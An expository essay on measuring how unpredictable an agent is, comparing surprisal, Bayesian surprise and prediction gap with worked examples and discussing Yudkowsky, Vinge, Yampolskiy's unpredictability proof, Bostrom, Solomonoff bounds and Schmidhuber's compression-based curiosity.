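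The prior sets a second limit. If the predictor has two hypotheses with even credences, no action, however improbable, can give her more than 1 bit of Bayesian surprise, because it can at most double her credence in one of them. Bayesian surprise is large only if she sees an action she thought unlikely and comes to believe a hypothesis she also thought unlikely.

Unlike surprisal, Bayesian surprise does not add up over successive actions, because the total depends on how often the predictor updates. If she watches the agent go left and then right, updating after each move, she gets 0.531 + 0.737 = 1.268 bits. If she instead learns of both moves at once, she ends with the credences she began with, so her surprise is zero. For "left, left", updating after each move gives less surprise than updating once on both, 0.627 bits compared with 0.905.

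These differences in surprise cancel out on average, so the amount the predictor expects to learn doesn't depend on when she looks. Before the first move, she expects 0.531 bits from it and 0.211 bits from the second. If she plans to look only after both moves, she gives a probability of 0.82 to seeing two moves in the same direction, so she expects 0.82 × 0.905 = 0.742 bits, which is the same total.

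### How surprise fades as the predictor learns

A more realistic predictor might consider more than two hypotheses. Suppose she thinks that the agent has some fixed chance p of going left each turn, but she has no idea what p is. She could start with a uniform prior, which spreads her credence evenly over every value of p from 0 to 1.

Her forecast for the first move is 0.5, so either direction has a surprisal of 1 bit. After a "left", Bayes' rule multiplies her credence in each value of p by p / 0.5. This shifts credence toward higher values and gives a posterior density of 2p. The move's surprisal under each hypothesis, averaged over this posterior, is 0.72 bits, so her Bayesian surprise is about 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. That is roughly half of what the predictor with two hypotheses got from the same move, because many values of p are close to 0.5 and a single move to the left is weak evidence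 for or against them.

If the agent goes left again, her surprisal is 0.58 bits and her Bayesian surprise is 0.10 bits. The following table continues the example for an agent that goes left 70% of the time. It assumes that she has seen exactly that share of moves to the left so far, and the averages weight "left" by 0.7 and "right" by 0.3 (on the first move this makes no difference):

| Moves already seen | Bayesian surprise of "left" | Bayesian surprise of "right" | Average Bayesian surprise | Average surprisal |
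|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.279 | 0.279 | 0.279 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.029 | 0.114 | 0.054 | 0.885 |
| 100 | 0.0031 | 0.016 | 0.0070 | 0.881 |
| 1,000 | 0.00031 | 0.0017 | 0.00072 | 0.881 |

Average surprisal soon settles at the agent's entropy, but average Bayesian surprise keeps falling. After many moves, it falls tenfold each time the number of moves increases tenfold.

Baldi derived this pattern in 2002 for two kinds of data. For yes-or-no outcomes, the surprise of the next observation after N others is at most about (1 − p) / (pN), where p is the long-run frequency of the outcome that occurs. For measurements that follow a bell curve with a known spread, the limit is about 1 / (2N). Both formulas use natural logarithms, so we multiply by 1.44 to get bits. Baldi put the prior first in the KL divergence, but surprise declines at the same rate with the posterior first. Storck and colleagues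 had already noted in 1995 that the rewards they tested shrink as 1/N.

The 1/N comes from two effects of accumulating observations. Each new move is one observation among N, so it shifts the predictor's estimate of p by an amount proportional to 1/N. Her uncertainty about p also shrinks, with a width proportional to 1/√N. For small shifts, KL divergence is proportional to the squared shift divided by the squared width, which is 1/N² divided by 1/N, or 1/N.

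In the left-right setting, the average surprise is about 0.72/N bits for any chance of going left other than 0 or 1. If the agent always goes left, surprise falls faster, roughly as 1/N². It also falls faster if the predictor has only a few distinct hypotheses. With "mostly left" and "mostly right", each extra move to the left multiplies the odds in favor of "mostly left" by nine, so if the odds start even, five more lefts than rights bring them to about 59,000 to 1.

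All of this assumes that the agent's habits stay the same. Modirshanechi and colleagues study observers who believe that their environment may change abruptly at any time. A predictor who believes this about an agent never becomes certain of its current habits, and she can infer from a few odd moves that they have changed. Her Bayesian surprise therefore need not fall to zero over time.

Baldi also warned that when data stop being surprising, the observer has learned what her hypotheses allow, but the hypotheses themselves may be poor. An agent that strictly alternates between left and right would soon cease to surprise the predictor with the uniform prior. She would be confident that its chance of going left is about one half and would never notice the pattern.

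### What this means for agents

On this view, an action is more surprising the more it changes what the predictor believes about the agent. Itti and Baldi mention finding "surprising agents in crowds" as a possible use of their measure. If someone walks through a station in a way that fits what a guard believes about commuters, the guard is barely surprised, even if nobody has taken that exact path before. The surprise is large if the path makes the guard reconsider what the person is doing there.

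For this to work, the predictor's hypotheses have to be about the agent. If she sees a neighbor leave home with an umbrella, she may learn nothing new about the neighbor but a lot about the weather. Bayesian surprise over all her beliefs would include what she learned about the weather. To measure how surprising the neighbor is, she has to compare only her credences about the neighbor before and after the action. The measure also doesn't distinguish useful lessons from useless ones. Baldi gives the example of someone searching the web for a car who comes across a picture of Marilyn Monroe, which may be very surprising even though it has nothing to do with the search.

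The view also makes unpredictability depend on how well the predictor knows the agent. A stranger's first few actions can be very surprising, but the same actions may barely be surprising after years of acquaintance. This makes it hard to give an agent a single long-run score. For an agent with fixed habits, average surprisal per action settles to a stable number, but average Bayesian surprise per action goes to zero, so anyone reporting it has to say how much the predictor had already seen.

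The total Bayesian surprise a predictor can expect is also limited if she has a finite list of hypotheses. She can't expect to learn more than it would take to identify the right one, so the expected total is at most the entropy of her prior. In the left-right example, this is 1 bit. She expects 0.531 bits from the first move and 0.211 from the second, which leaves about a quarter of a bit for all later moves. With a uniform prior over the agent's chance of going left, the expected total has no limit, but it grows slowly. Moves 101 to 1,000 together add about 1.7 bits, and the next 9,000 add about the same.

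## The view that more intelligent agents are more surprising

Neither surprisal nor Bayesian surprise depends on how skilled the agent is. But people often connect unpredictability with intelligence, and they have a reason to, because a weak chess player can't predict a strong one's next move.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and rationality, discussed this case in several short essays. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) asks what it means for him to believe that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, is a highly intelligent player when he can't predict Kasparov's moves. He imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky can only guess either player's next move by looking for the best move he can find himself, so he makes the same forecast for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player affects only his forecast of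 the result. He gives more probability to final positions in which Kasparov has won than to draws or wins for Mr. G, and the better he thinks Kasparov is, the more probability he gives to those wins.

His other example is a visitor whose friend drives her to the airport through a city she doesn't know. At each intersection she can't predict whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight, but she is confident they will reach the airport. If the drive has ten intersections and she gives each direction a probability of 1/3, the whole route has a surprisal of about 16 bits. If she is 99% sure of reaching the airport, arriving has a surprisal of less than 0.02 bits.

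Most forecasts don't work like this. An astronomer who wants to know where the planets will be in a century calculates forward step by step from where they are now. Some processes allow a shortcut. If a coin turns over once a minute, we can say which side will show after 100 minutes without working through the first 99, but we can predict any minute in between just as easily. The passenger can predict the destination but none of the turns, even if she doesn't know where in the city the drive starts. She does need to know that her friend wants to get her to the airport, plans well enough to do it and knows the roads.

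### Replacing Kasparov with random draws

Yudkowsky argues that this kind of unpredictability is nothing like a random number generator's. In his thought experiment, someone shows him chess positions and he estimates how likely Kasparov would be to make each legal move. He thinks Kasparov is more likely to open with the king's pawn than with the pawn in front of the king's knight, and that Kasparov won't make a move that allows checkmate on the next turn. Yudkowsky also assumes that his forecasts are calibrated, which is easy to achieve, since he could simply give each of 37 legal moves a probability of 1/37.

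A computer then takes Kasparov's place and picks each move at random, using the probabilities Yudkowsky assigned to Kasparov's moves. Yudkowsky's forecast on every turn is therefore the same for both opponents. But he would lose badly to Kasparov and easily beat the computer. He always plays the best move he can find, and the computer plays that move only some of the time.

Calibration does not prevent this. Suppose Yudkowsky gives a combined probability of 5% on each turn to moves that look like blunders to him. In a game of 40 moves, Kasparov and the substitute will each make about two such moves on average. Most of the substitute's will be real blunders, while most of Kasparov's will be good moves that Yudkowsky failed to understand.

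Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article from an online encyclopedia, retells the story with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov, and explains why a surprising move is a good sign from Deep Blue but a bad sign from the random substitute. Deep Blue plays the move it rates highest. If it plays one that the predictor thought unlikely, it must have rated that move above the ones she thought more likely, so the move is probably better than she realized. When the random substitute plays an unlikely move, she has no reason to raise her estimate of that move.

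Suppose a predictor thinks a certain queen sacrifice has a 2% chance of being a winning move and is otherwise a blunder. She expects Kasparov to play it only if it wins, so she gives a 2% probability to him playing it. The substitute plays it with 2% probability whether it wins or not.

| | Kasparov plays it | The substitute plays it |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal of the move (bits) | 5.64 | 5.64 |
| Credence that it wins, before | 0.02 | 0.02 |
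| Credence that it wins, after | 1 | 0.02 |
| Bayesian surprise about whether it wins (bits) | 5.64 | 0 |

Surprisal and entropy depend only on the probabilities the observer gives to moves, and she gives the same probabilities for both players. So no measure computed from those probabilities alone can distinguish skill from noise.

Bayesian surprise separates them in the table only because it measures what she learns about the sacrifice, not about the player. A strong player's move is evidence about the position, just as the neighbor's umbrella was evidence about the weather. Suppose instead that her two hypotheses are about who is playing, "Kasparov" or "the substitute". The sacrifice has a probability of 0.02 under both, so seeing it doesn't change her credences and its Bayesian surprise is zero. To tell them apart, she would have to look at something other than how likely the moves were,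 such as who wins.

The prediction gap also distinguishes the two players. It is zero for the substitute, whose true probabilities are the ones she stated. If Kasparov always makes the same move in the same position, his entropy is zero, so the prediction gap equals her average surprisal. But she can't calculate the gap without knowing Kasparov's true probabilities.

The probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each given the moves before it. If the predictor makes the same forecast for Kasparov and the substitute at every point in every possible game, she should give each complete game the same probability for both players, and so expect them to win equally often. She doesn't, and Arbital attributes this to her limited ability to compute. She can't follow her own forecasts through all the games they allow, so she judges the result separately. With unlimited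 time to think, she would know whether the queen sacrifice works, because the rules of chess already determine the answer.

The airport passenger has the more ordinary problem of lacking a map, which no amount of thinking would supply. Without contradiction, she can believe both that each turn is equally likely to be left or right and that the turns will lead to the airport, because her friend knows the way and she doesn't.

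### Random players, pinballs and thermostats

One reader of Yudkowsky's essays pointed out that an opponent that picks legal moves at random also fits the description. You can't predict its moves, but you can be confident that you will win, and you become more confident as its moves get stranger.

So unpredictable moves with a predictable result are not enough to show intelligence. Unlike the random player, Kasparov is trying to bring about the predictable result. The random player's defeat is also predictable only against a competent opponent. If it plays another random player, the winner is unpredictable, whereas Kasparov beats almost anyone.

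Another reader, commenting on *Belief in Intelligence*, noted that a pinball's path off the bumpers is very hard to calculate, yet everyone knows the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom, and asked whether this makes gravity intelligent. A third reader pointed out that if you know the probability of each bounce, you can work out that the ball will reach the bottom without thinking about where it is "trying" to go. But the probabilities of Kasparov's individual moves don't tell you that he will win unless you also know that he wants to.

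We can test this with Yudkowsky's substitution, which replaces the ball or Kasparov with a simulation that acts at random with the right probabilities. The simulated ball still ends up in the hole, but the simulated Kasparov plays much worse chess than the real one.

The thermostat is a harder case, and the reader who raised it thought none of Yudkowsky's examples were mysterious. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature indefinitely, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The heating varies to keep the temperature constant, and the reader argued that Kasparov and the driver likewise vary their actions to reach a predictable result.

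A thermostat also passes the substitution test. If the heating came on at random, as often as she expects at each hour, the room would get too hot whenever she had guests and too cold in a sudden frost. This objection seems right, because the pattern Yudkowsky describes is a sign that something steers toward a result, as a thermostat does. He partly concedes this when he calls "intelligence" too narrow a word for these cases and prefers "optimization process", which he also applies to natural selection.

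But the thermostat and Kasparov are unpredictable for different reasons, which matters for any theory that links surprise to intelligence. Someone who can't see the room's temperature can't predict when the thermostat will click, but with a thermometer she could predict every click. Kasparov's opponent sees the same board he does and still can't predict his moves, because she lacks his ability at chess.

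### Vinge's principle

The idea that an observer's lack of ability limits prediction is older than these essays. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, tried to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell turned it down, writing: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't work out what a much smarter character would do.

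Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* claims that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. If you knew where Deep Blue would move, you could make that move yourself and play at least as well as it did. Its programmers therefore had to give up being able to predict its moves in order to build a program that played better than they did.

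The principle doesn't apply to simple games like tic-tac-toe, where a person may already know the best move and no agent can improve on it. Arbital also limits the claim about chess to predictions made "without machine aid". A reader objected that we could in theory work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper and get every move right. This would take far too long to be useful in a game, but it means that someone with enough time and a copy of the program could predict a player she could never beat unaided. The principle is therefore about what a predictor can do in the time she has.

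Yudkowsky concludes in *Vingean reflection* that anyone who designs an agent smarter than herself has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the agent will do. Deep Blue's programmers were in this position. They knew how it searched through possible continuations, so they could infer that it was trying to win and was likely to be good at it.

### Yampolskiy's proof

In a paper that appeared online in 2019 and in a journal in 2020, Yampolskiy tried to turn this idea into a theorem. He defines the unpredictability of AI as our inability to predict, precisely and consistently, which specific actions an intelligent system will take to achieve its objectives, even if we know its ultimate goals. He adds that statistical predictions can still be better than random.

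The proof is short and works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then she can make the same decisions herself.
3. That makes her as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

In chess, someone who can predict an agent's decisions can plausibly make them too, as long as she has each prediction in time to play it. The argument that she is therefore as smart as the agent fails when she depends on outside help. If she runs a copy of the agent's program in advance, she can predict every decision without understanding any of them. She and the copy can then play as well as the agent, but few people would say she is as smart as it is. Vinge's principle avoids this case by excluding machine aid, and Yampolskiy's proof requires a similar condition.

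It is hard to deny that someone who can make the same decisions as a superintelligence in every situation is as smart as it is. Yudkowsky even thinks that predicting a stronger player's exact moves would take more skill than the player has, because the predictor would also have to foresee the player's mistakes. But matching only some of a superintelligence's decisions doesn't require equal intelligence. For example, a child who has mastered tic-tac-toe may be able to predict how a superintelligence would play it.

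The contradiction therefore arises only if the predictor gets every action right, so the argument rules out perfect prediction but not prediction with a single mistake. Yampolskiy's longer title for the journal version makes this fairly clear, since it refers to the impossibility of accurately predicting "all actions" of a smarter agent.

The theorem holds for predictors with very different average surprisal. Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between two options. One predictor gives a probability of 0.999 to the option she expects and is wrong once in a thousand times, so her average surprisal is 0.011 bits. Another has no idea which option the agent will choose and gives each a probability of 0.5, so her average surprisal is 1 bit, about 90 times as much.

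Yampolskiy is more cautious in a later paper with Mario Brcic, *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), which lists dozens of results about what AI or its users can't do and records whether each has a proof. The paper marks the unpredictability result as proved but not rigorously, with the query "definition of superhuman?" Brcic and Yampolskiy explain that the proof depends on an unstated definition of superhuman intelligence and does not rule out predictions that are imperfect but precise enough. They then ask how much predictability would be sufficient, which the proof doesn't establish.

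The same survey includes a result that agents can be unpredictable to each other even without a difference in intelligence. If players in a game are unsure of each other's payoffs, even perfectly rational ones can fail to predict each other. Each player's actions affect how the others behave, so the behavior they are all trying to predict keeps changing. Brcic and Yampolskiy mark this result as proved without qualification, and note that further assumptions can make the players predictable.

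Yampolskiy has otherwise kept to the original claim. He repeated the definition and the proof word for word in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), and a popular version, *Unpredictability of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), still proposes Bayesian surprise as the measure. His book *AI* (2024) has "Unpredictable" in its subtitle and a chapter on the subject.

### From the proof to an amount of surprise

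After the proof, Yampolskiy writes that Bayesian surprise can formally measure unpredictability. He then offers what he calls a simple heuristic, that surprise is "proportionate to the difference in intelligence" between predictor and agent. He gives no derivation or data for it, and he doesn't say what scale to measure intelligence on.

The proof can't fill this gap, because it shows only that perfect prediction is impossible. But Yudkowsky's substitute suggests how to get a number from the same reasoning. Suppose an agent wins 99% of its games against a certain opponent, and no unaided person can win more than 10%. An unaided person who predicts the agent's moves could play this opponent by drawing each of her moves at random from her forecast of the agent's move. She would win at most 10% of the time, so her forecasts must be far enough from the agent's true probabilities to account for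 the difference between 99% and 10%.

KL divergence gives a minimum for how far. Two players' complete games must differ by at least as much as their results do, because the result is part of the game. For the results, the KL divergence is at least:

0.99 × log₂ (0.99 / 0.10) + 0.01 × log₂ (0.01 / 0.90) = 3.21 bits

The divergence for a complete game is the sum of the average prediction gaps on the agent's moves. If the agent makes 40 moves, the gap must average at least 0.08 bits per move.

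This is a real minimum, which the original proof doesn't provide, but it is very low. A predictor could reach it by giving each move the agent actually makes a probability of about 0.95, which most people would call excellent prediction. She would still play badly if she followed her forecasts, because she could go wrong on any of the 40 moves and would reproduce the agent's whole game only about one time in ten. An agent can therefore be much more able than the predictor and still surprise her very little per move.

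The minimum also applies to the prediction gap, not to Bayesian surprise. The two are easy to confuse. One of Yudkowsky's readers recommended "Bayesian surprise" as the formal version of his idea, but then described the prediction gap, which is the divergence between Kasparov's true move probabilities and the guessed ones.

Bayesian surprise doesn't fit Yampolskiy's definition well, because his definition is about failing to predict specific actions. Someone who has watched a superhuman chess program for years still can't predict its next move, so by his definition it is as unpredictable to her as ever. But her Bayesian surprise about the program has faded, as it does for any agent with fixed habits. It would stay high only if her hypotheses were about something she hasn't yet learned, such as which moves are good in each new position. Yampolskiy doesn't say which beliefs he has in mind.

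He does point out that the developers of Deep Blue, of IBM's quiz-playing program Watson and of AlphaZero could predict only that their systems would try to win, not what they would decide on each turn. This fits the view that intelligence makes agents unpredictable, but the developers of a program that picks moves at random couldn't predict its next move either. To support the heuristic, these examples would have to show that surprise increases with ability.

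Yampolskiy cites Yudkowsky's essays for the heuristic, but they support it less than he suggests. Yudkowsky does say that you can't predict exactly what a better player will do. But in his essays, the move forecasts are the same for Kasparov and Mr. G, despite their different abilities, and also for Kasparov and his random substitute. A belief about a player's intelligence instead affects the forecast of who will win.

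### What people can still predict about a smarter agent

Vinge made a much stronger claim than the one in Yampolskiy's proof. In a 1993 paper on the "technological singularity", the point at which machines become more intelligent than people, he wrote that science fiction writers had begun to feel an "opaque wall across the future". Yampolskiy devotes a section of his paper to people who disagreed.

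The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), calls unpredictability a "very strong claim" because it means that we know little about a future with superintelligence and also can't know more. He argues that if this were true, we would have no reason to try to make the future go well, since we couldn't anticipate the effects of our actions. He thinks we can predict, for example, that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thinks that if there were several competing superintelligences, we could use economics to predict something about how they would behave.

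Bostrom's most ambitious suggestion is to predict the distant future from the values of a superintelligence's creators. They can influence what it wants, and it will be powerful enough to get it, so we would only need to list the values they are likely to have and work out which state of the world each one favors most. He compares these states to attractors, toward which the world moves once it is on the right track. This is the airport passenger's reasoning on a much larger scale, and it also depends on knowing what the agent wants. Bostrom acknowledges that a serious mistake could leave a superintelligence with values nobody intended, which would make the forecast wrong.

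Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, thought it "ridiculous" to claim that we can't make useful predictions about a world dominated by AI. He thought predictions might be much less reliable than before, but we could at least exclude some possibilities, starting with whatever the laws of physics forbid. This kind of prediction has an advantage over Bostrom's because it doesn't require knowing the agent's goals. Arbital gives the example of finding an alien machine with superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for.

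None of this conflicts with Yampolskiy's theorem, which is about specific actions. He agrees that we can usually predict what an intelligent system will do overall without knowing the steps, much as we can predict common physical processes without following individual atoms. He cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied cellular automata, simple grid-based programs whose exact behavior may be impossible to find without running them step by step. They showed that some of these programs can still be predicted at a coarser level. Other writers are less optimistic about predicting agents that might use strategies nobody has imagined.

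Whether a more intelligent agent is more surprising depends partly on what the predictor is trying to predict. If she gives one player a 60% chance of beating Mr. G, a win has a surprisal of 0.74 bits. If she gives Kasparov a 99% chance against the same opponent, his win has a surprisal of less than 0.02 bits. She may have no idea how either player would win, but the stronger player's win surprises her less.

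## Is an agent that acts at random unpredictable?

Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin each turn, going left on heads and right on tails, and the predictor knows this. Each move has a surprisal of 1 bit, which is the highest average possible for an agent with two options when the predictor knows its probabilities. Each move's Bayesian surprise is zero, because the move doesn't change the predictor's beliefs about the agent. Both values stay the same however long the predictor watches. The agent is therefore as unpredictable as one with two options can be if unpredictability means repeatedly doing improbable things, but not at all unpredictable if it means repeatedly changing the predictor's beliefs.

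### Television snow

Baldi raised the same puzzle about television snow, the random flicker on an old set with no signal. Snow is the most boring thing on television, yet it carries the most information by Shannon's measure. Recording it exactly takes a very large number of bits, although something that looks like it is easy to produce. Baldi adds that a more complex model of television pictures would still assign snow a very low probability, so the paradox would remain.

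His answer is that television snow is surprising only when it starts. A viewer who expected an ordinary picture may wonder whether the cause is a storm, an earthquake, a military coup or a toddler playing with the controls. Bayesian surprise and Shannon information are both high at that moment. A few seconds later she expects random dots, so each new frame has no Bayesian surprise, although it still carries megabytes of Shannon information. Itti and Baldi make a similar point about a light that keeps blinking, which is surprising only for a moment.

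An agent that starts acting at random can cause Bayesian surprise when the predictor discovers the change, but not afterwards. Suppose an agent has gone left all day, and the predictor is 99% sure that it always will. She gives the remaining 1% to the hypothesis that it is now tossing a fair coin to choose between left and right. If the agent then goes right, the move has a surprisal of 7.64 bits, because she gave it a probability of 0.005. Only the coin hypothesis allows that move, so her credence in it rises from 0.01 to 1, and the Bayesian surprise is 6.64 bits. Each later move has a surprisal of 1 bit and a Bayesian surprise of zero.

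*Seeing Patterns in Randomness* (Maguire, Moser and colleagues, 2019) compares two records of 30 coin tosses, one with no obvious pattern and one that is all zeros. A fair coin is equally likely to produce either, so someone with no doubt that the coin is fair gets 30 bits of surprisal and no Bayesian surprise from each. Few people are ever that certain, and most would find the zeros much stranger. Maguire and colleagues' explanation is that we are surprised by patterns where we expected noise, and the zeros can be described much more briefly than the other record.

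A Bayesian predictor can get a similar result by allowing a small chance that the agent isn't tossing a coin. If she gives a probability of one in a million to the hypothesis that the agent always goes left, 30 moves to the left make her 99.9% sure of it. Her Bayesian surprise for the whole run is 19.9 bits, compared with almost nothing for a run with no pattern. Surprisal ranks the two runs the other way round, at 19.9 bits for the 30 lefts and 30 bits for the patternless run. This is because her small doubt about the coin made the 30 lefts about a thousand times more probable than any particular patternless run.

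### The uncertainty that watching can remove

The Bayesian surprise of an action is its surprisal minus the posterior average of its surprisals under each hypothesis. To calculate how much Bayesian surprise to expect from the agent's next move, a predictor averages both parts over all the actions, weighting each action by the probability P(a) that she gives it.

The surprisal averages to the entropy of her forecast. The part she subtracts becomes:

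Σ P(a) × P(h | a) × (−log₂ P(a | h))

where the sum is over every combination of an action and a hypothesis. Both P(a) × P(h | a) and P(h) × P(a | h) are the probability that h is true and the agent does a, so she can replace one with the other:

Σ P(h) × P(a | h) × (−log₂ P(a | h))

For any single hypothesis, adding this up over the actions gives P(h) times the entropy that the action would have for someone certain of h. Adding up over the hypotheses then gives the average of those entropies. So:

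expected Bayesian surprise = entropy of the forecast − average entropy within hypotheses

This difference is the mutual information between the action and the hypothesis. It is the part of the predictor's uncertainty about the next action that she would lose if she learned which hypothesis was true.

The following predictors all give "left" a probability of 0.5 on the first move, so surprisal is 1 bit for each of them. They differ in how much they expect to learn, in bits:

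| What the predictor believes about the agent | Entropy of forecast | Average entropy within hypotheses | Expected Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| It tosses a fair coin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| It has a fixed chance of going left, which could be anything | 1 | 0.721 | 0.279 |
| It is "mostly left" or "mostly right" | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| It always goes left or always goes right | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Her expected Bayesian surprise is also equal to her expected prediction gap. Her forecast of 0.5 leaves a gap of 0.531 bits whether "mostly left" or "mostly right" is true, so the average over her hypotheses is 0.531 bits. For the coin-tosser the gap is zero, because knowing the agent better would not improve anyone's forecast.

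This result depends on the direction of the KL divergence. Baldi's original definition put the prior first, and he noted that its average is the reverse of mutual information. That definition would give the predictor in the last row infinite surprise after a single move, because the move reduces one of her credences to zero. Putting the posterior first gives 1 bit, the uncertainty that the move resolves.

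### Limits on the total

With a finite list of hypotheses, the total Bayesian surprise that a predictor expects can't exceed the entropy of her prior. The surprise she expects on each turn equals the expected fall in her entropy over the hypotheses, so the total is the entropy of her prior minus the entropy she expects to have at the end. That final entropy can't be negative, so the total can't be more than the entropy of her prior.

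In the left-right example, that limit is 1 bit. Her surprisal has no limit, because even someone who knew which hypothesis was true would average 0.469 bits per turn:

| Turns | Expected total surprisal (bits) | Expected total Bayesian surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.531 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 0.742 |
| 10 | 5.69 | 0.997 |
| 100 | 47.9 | just under 1 |

She expects these totals given her own beliefs, but the truth may be something she thought unlikely. For example, the predictor who was 99% sure the agent would keep going left had a prior entropy of only 0.081 bits, but a single move to the right gave her 6.64 bits of Bayesian surprise.

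In *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013) add up the Bayesian surprise that a predictor expects from each turn, then average the total over what the agent really does. For a predictor who starts with 1,000 equally credible hypotheses, and so a prior entropy of about 10 bits, they construct a case in which this average is more than 32 bits. They also prove that it is always finite if one of her hypotheses is true.

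The total prediction gap has a simpler limit. Let w be the predictor's prior credence in the true hypothesis.

1. Her probability for any sequence of actions is a weighted sum over her hypotheses, so it is at least w times the probability under the true one.
2. Her total surprisal therefore exceeds that of someone who knew the truth from the start by at most log₂ (1/w), whatever the agent does.
3. The total prediction gap is the average of this excess over everything the agent might do, so it is also at most log₂ (1/w).

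In the left-right example, w is 0.5 and the limit is 1 bit. If she gave the truth only one chance in a million, she loses an average of at most 20 bits through ignorance, even if she watches the agent forever. The average of log₂ (1/w) over her hypotheses, weighted by her credences, is the entropy of her prior, so that entropy limits her expected Bayesian surprise.

Lattimore and colleagues credit the bound to Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of induction, who published it in 1978. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) gives the short derivation and applies it to Solomonoff's own prior. This prior covers every process that a computer program can describe and assigns higher probability to processes with shorter programs. If the shortest program for the agent's behavior is K bits long, the total prediction gap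 is at most about K bits. Solomonoff notes in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* that such a limit doesn't grow with the length of the sequence, so the errors have to shrink quickly. No computer can calculate this prior exactly, so people have to approximate it.

The bound applies to the average, and an unlucky predictor can do much worse. Lattimore and colleagues illustrate this with two hypotheses, a fair coin and a process that always gives the same result. Suppose the predictor starts with equal credence in each, and the agent is really tossing a coin but happens to go left ten times in a row. She is now 99.9% sure that the agent always goes left, and her prediction gap on the next move alone is 4.5 bits.

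David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published a related theorem in 1962. According to QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Merging of Opinions*, it concerns two people with different priors who watch the same events. If neither rules out anything the other thinks possible, each should be certain that their forecasts of the whole future will eventually agree. The theorem doesn't give the log₂ (1/w) limit.

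QuantEcon simulates a skeptic and an optimist observing a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. The skeptic starts out giving heads a probability of 0.11, and the optimist 0.89. After 600 tosses, their forecasts differ by little more than one percentage point. But each toss still has an average surprisal of about 0.93 bits for both of them, because the coin is still just as random.

### Patterns that look like noise

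Schmidhuber rejects Shannon's notion of surprise. He imagines one observer who sits in the dark, which is completely predictable, and another who stares at a screen of white noise, which is completely unpredictable. Both are soon bored, he thinks because neither can find a shorter description of what they have seen. In his theory, data are interesting while an observer is learning to compress them better, and the number of bits saved measures how interesting they are.

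He came to this view partly by building curious machines. In 1990 he rewarded a learning system for its prediction errors, assuming it would improve wherever it made many. Follow-up work in 1991 rewarded improvement instead, because a system that seeks out errors may spend all its time on noise, such as the coin-tosser's actions.

This sounds much like the case for Bayesian surprise, but Schmidhuber warns that simple probabilistic models can miss regularities that a program could capture. His example is π, whose digits look random. A simple statistical learner given only the last few digits can't predict the next one better than chance, but a very short program can compute every digit.

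An agent could go left or right according to the binary digits of π. A predictor who thinks it has some fixed chance of going left will miss the pattern, just as she would if the agent strictly alternated, and her surprisal will stay at about 1 bit per move.

Another predictor is almost sure that the agent is tossing a fair coin, but gives a one-in-a-million chance that it is following π. Each move that fits π doubles the odds of that hypothesis, so after 20 such moves she considers the two hypotheses about equally likely, and after 30 she is 99.9% sure of π. Her total surprisal never exceeds about 20 bits, however many moves the agent makes. Bayesian surprise can therefore reflect this kind of regularity, but only if the predictor gave it some probability in advance.

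Compression progress can also happen when the agent does nothing. Suppose the first predictor has a record of 1,000 moves, which takes up about 1,000 bits. She later recognizes the digits of π in it and replaces most of the record with a short program. This is a lot of compression progress but no Bayesian surprise, because Bayesian surprise measures the effect of an observation and she has made no new one. An ideal Bayesian with π among her hypotheses would have noticed the fit as the moves came in.

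Schmidhuber also mentions that there is no general way to find the shortest program for a given set of data. So a predictor who has failed for years to find a pattern in an agent's moves can't conclude that there isn't one.

### Why an opponent cares about the coin

The predictor described so far only observes. In 1997, Schmidhuber had two learning programs compete by placing bets. Each bet on the results of computations that the other might not predict, and the winner took the loser's stake, so each program gained by learning regularities that its opponent had not learned.

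Matching pennies is a simpler game of this kind. The agent secretly picks left or right and the predictor guesses which. She wins a dollar from the agent if she is right and pays it a dollar if she is wrong. If she knows that the agent picks left with probability 0.9, she can always guess left and win an average of 80 cents per round. If the agent picks by tossing a fair coin, she breaks even on average whatever she guesses, even if she knows about the coin. Choosing actions at random with set probabilities is called a mixed strategy in game theory, and the fair coin is the agent's best one here.

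Once she knows which agent she is playing, neither agent's actions give her any Bayesian surprise, yet she wins an average of 80 cents a round from one and nothing from the other. Average surprisal distinguishes the two agents, at 0.469 bits for the one she can exploit and 1 bit for the coin-tosser. She can't exploit the coin-tosser because she remains uncertain about its next action, and Bayesian surprise doesn't measure that uncertainty.

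She can also use Bayesian surprise to judge whether watching the agent will increase her winnings. If she thinks the agent is either "mostly left" or "mostly right", she expects to break even on the first round. But the first move teaches her enough that she expects to win 64 cents on the second, and her expected winnings per round rise toward 80 cents as she learns more. If the agent instead flips a coin whose odds she already knows, watching teaches her nothing, so she has no reason to wait.

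The connection becomes exact if she divides all her money between left and right on each round, in proportion to her forecast, and gets back double whatever she put on the correct side. Her money is multiplied by 2 × P(a), so the number of times it doubles in a round is 1 minus the surprisal of the agent's move. Against a known coin-tosser, her money stays the same. Against an agent she knows to be "mostly left", it doubles about once every two rounds. If she has to find out which way the agent leans, the 1-bit limit means she always ends up with at least half as much as someone who knew from the start.

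### What the disagreement is about

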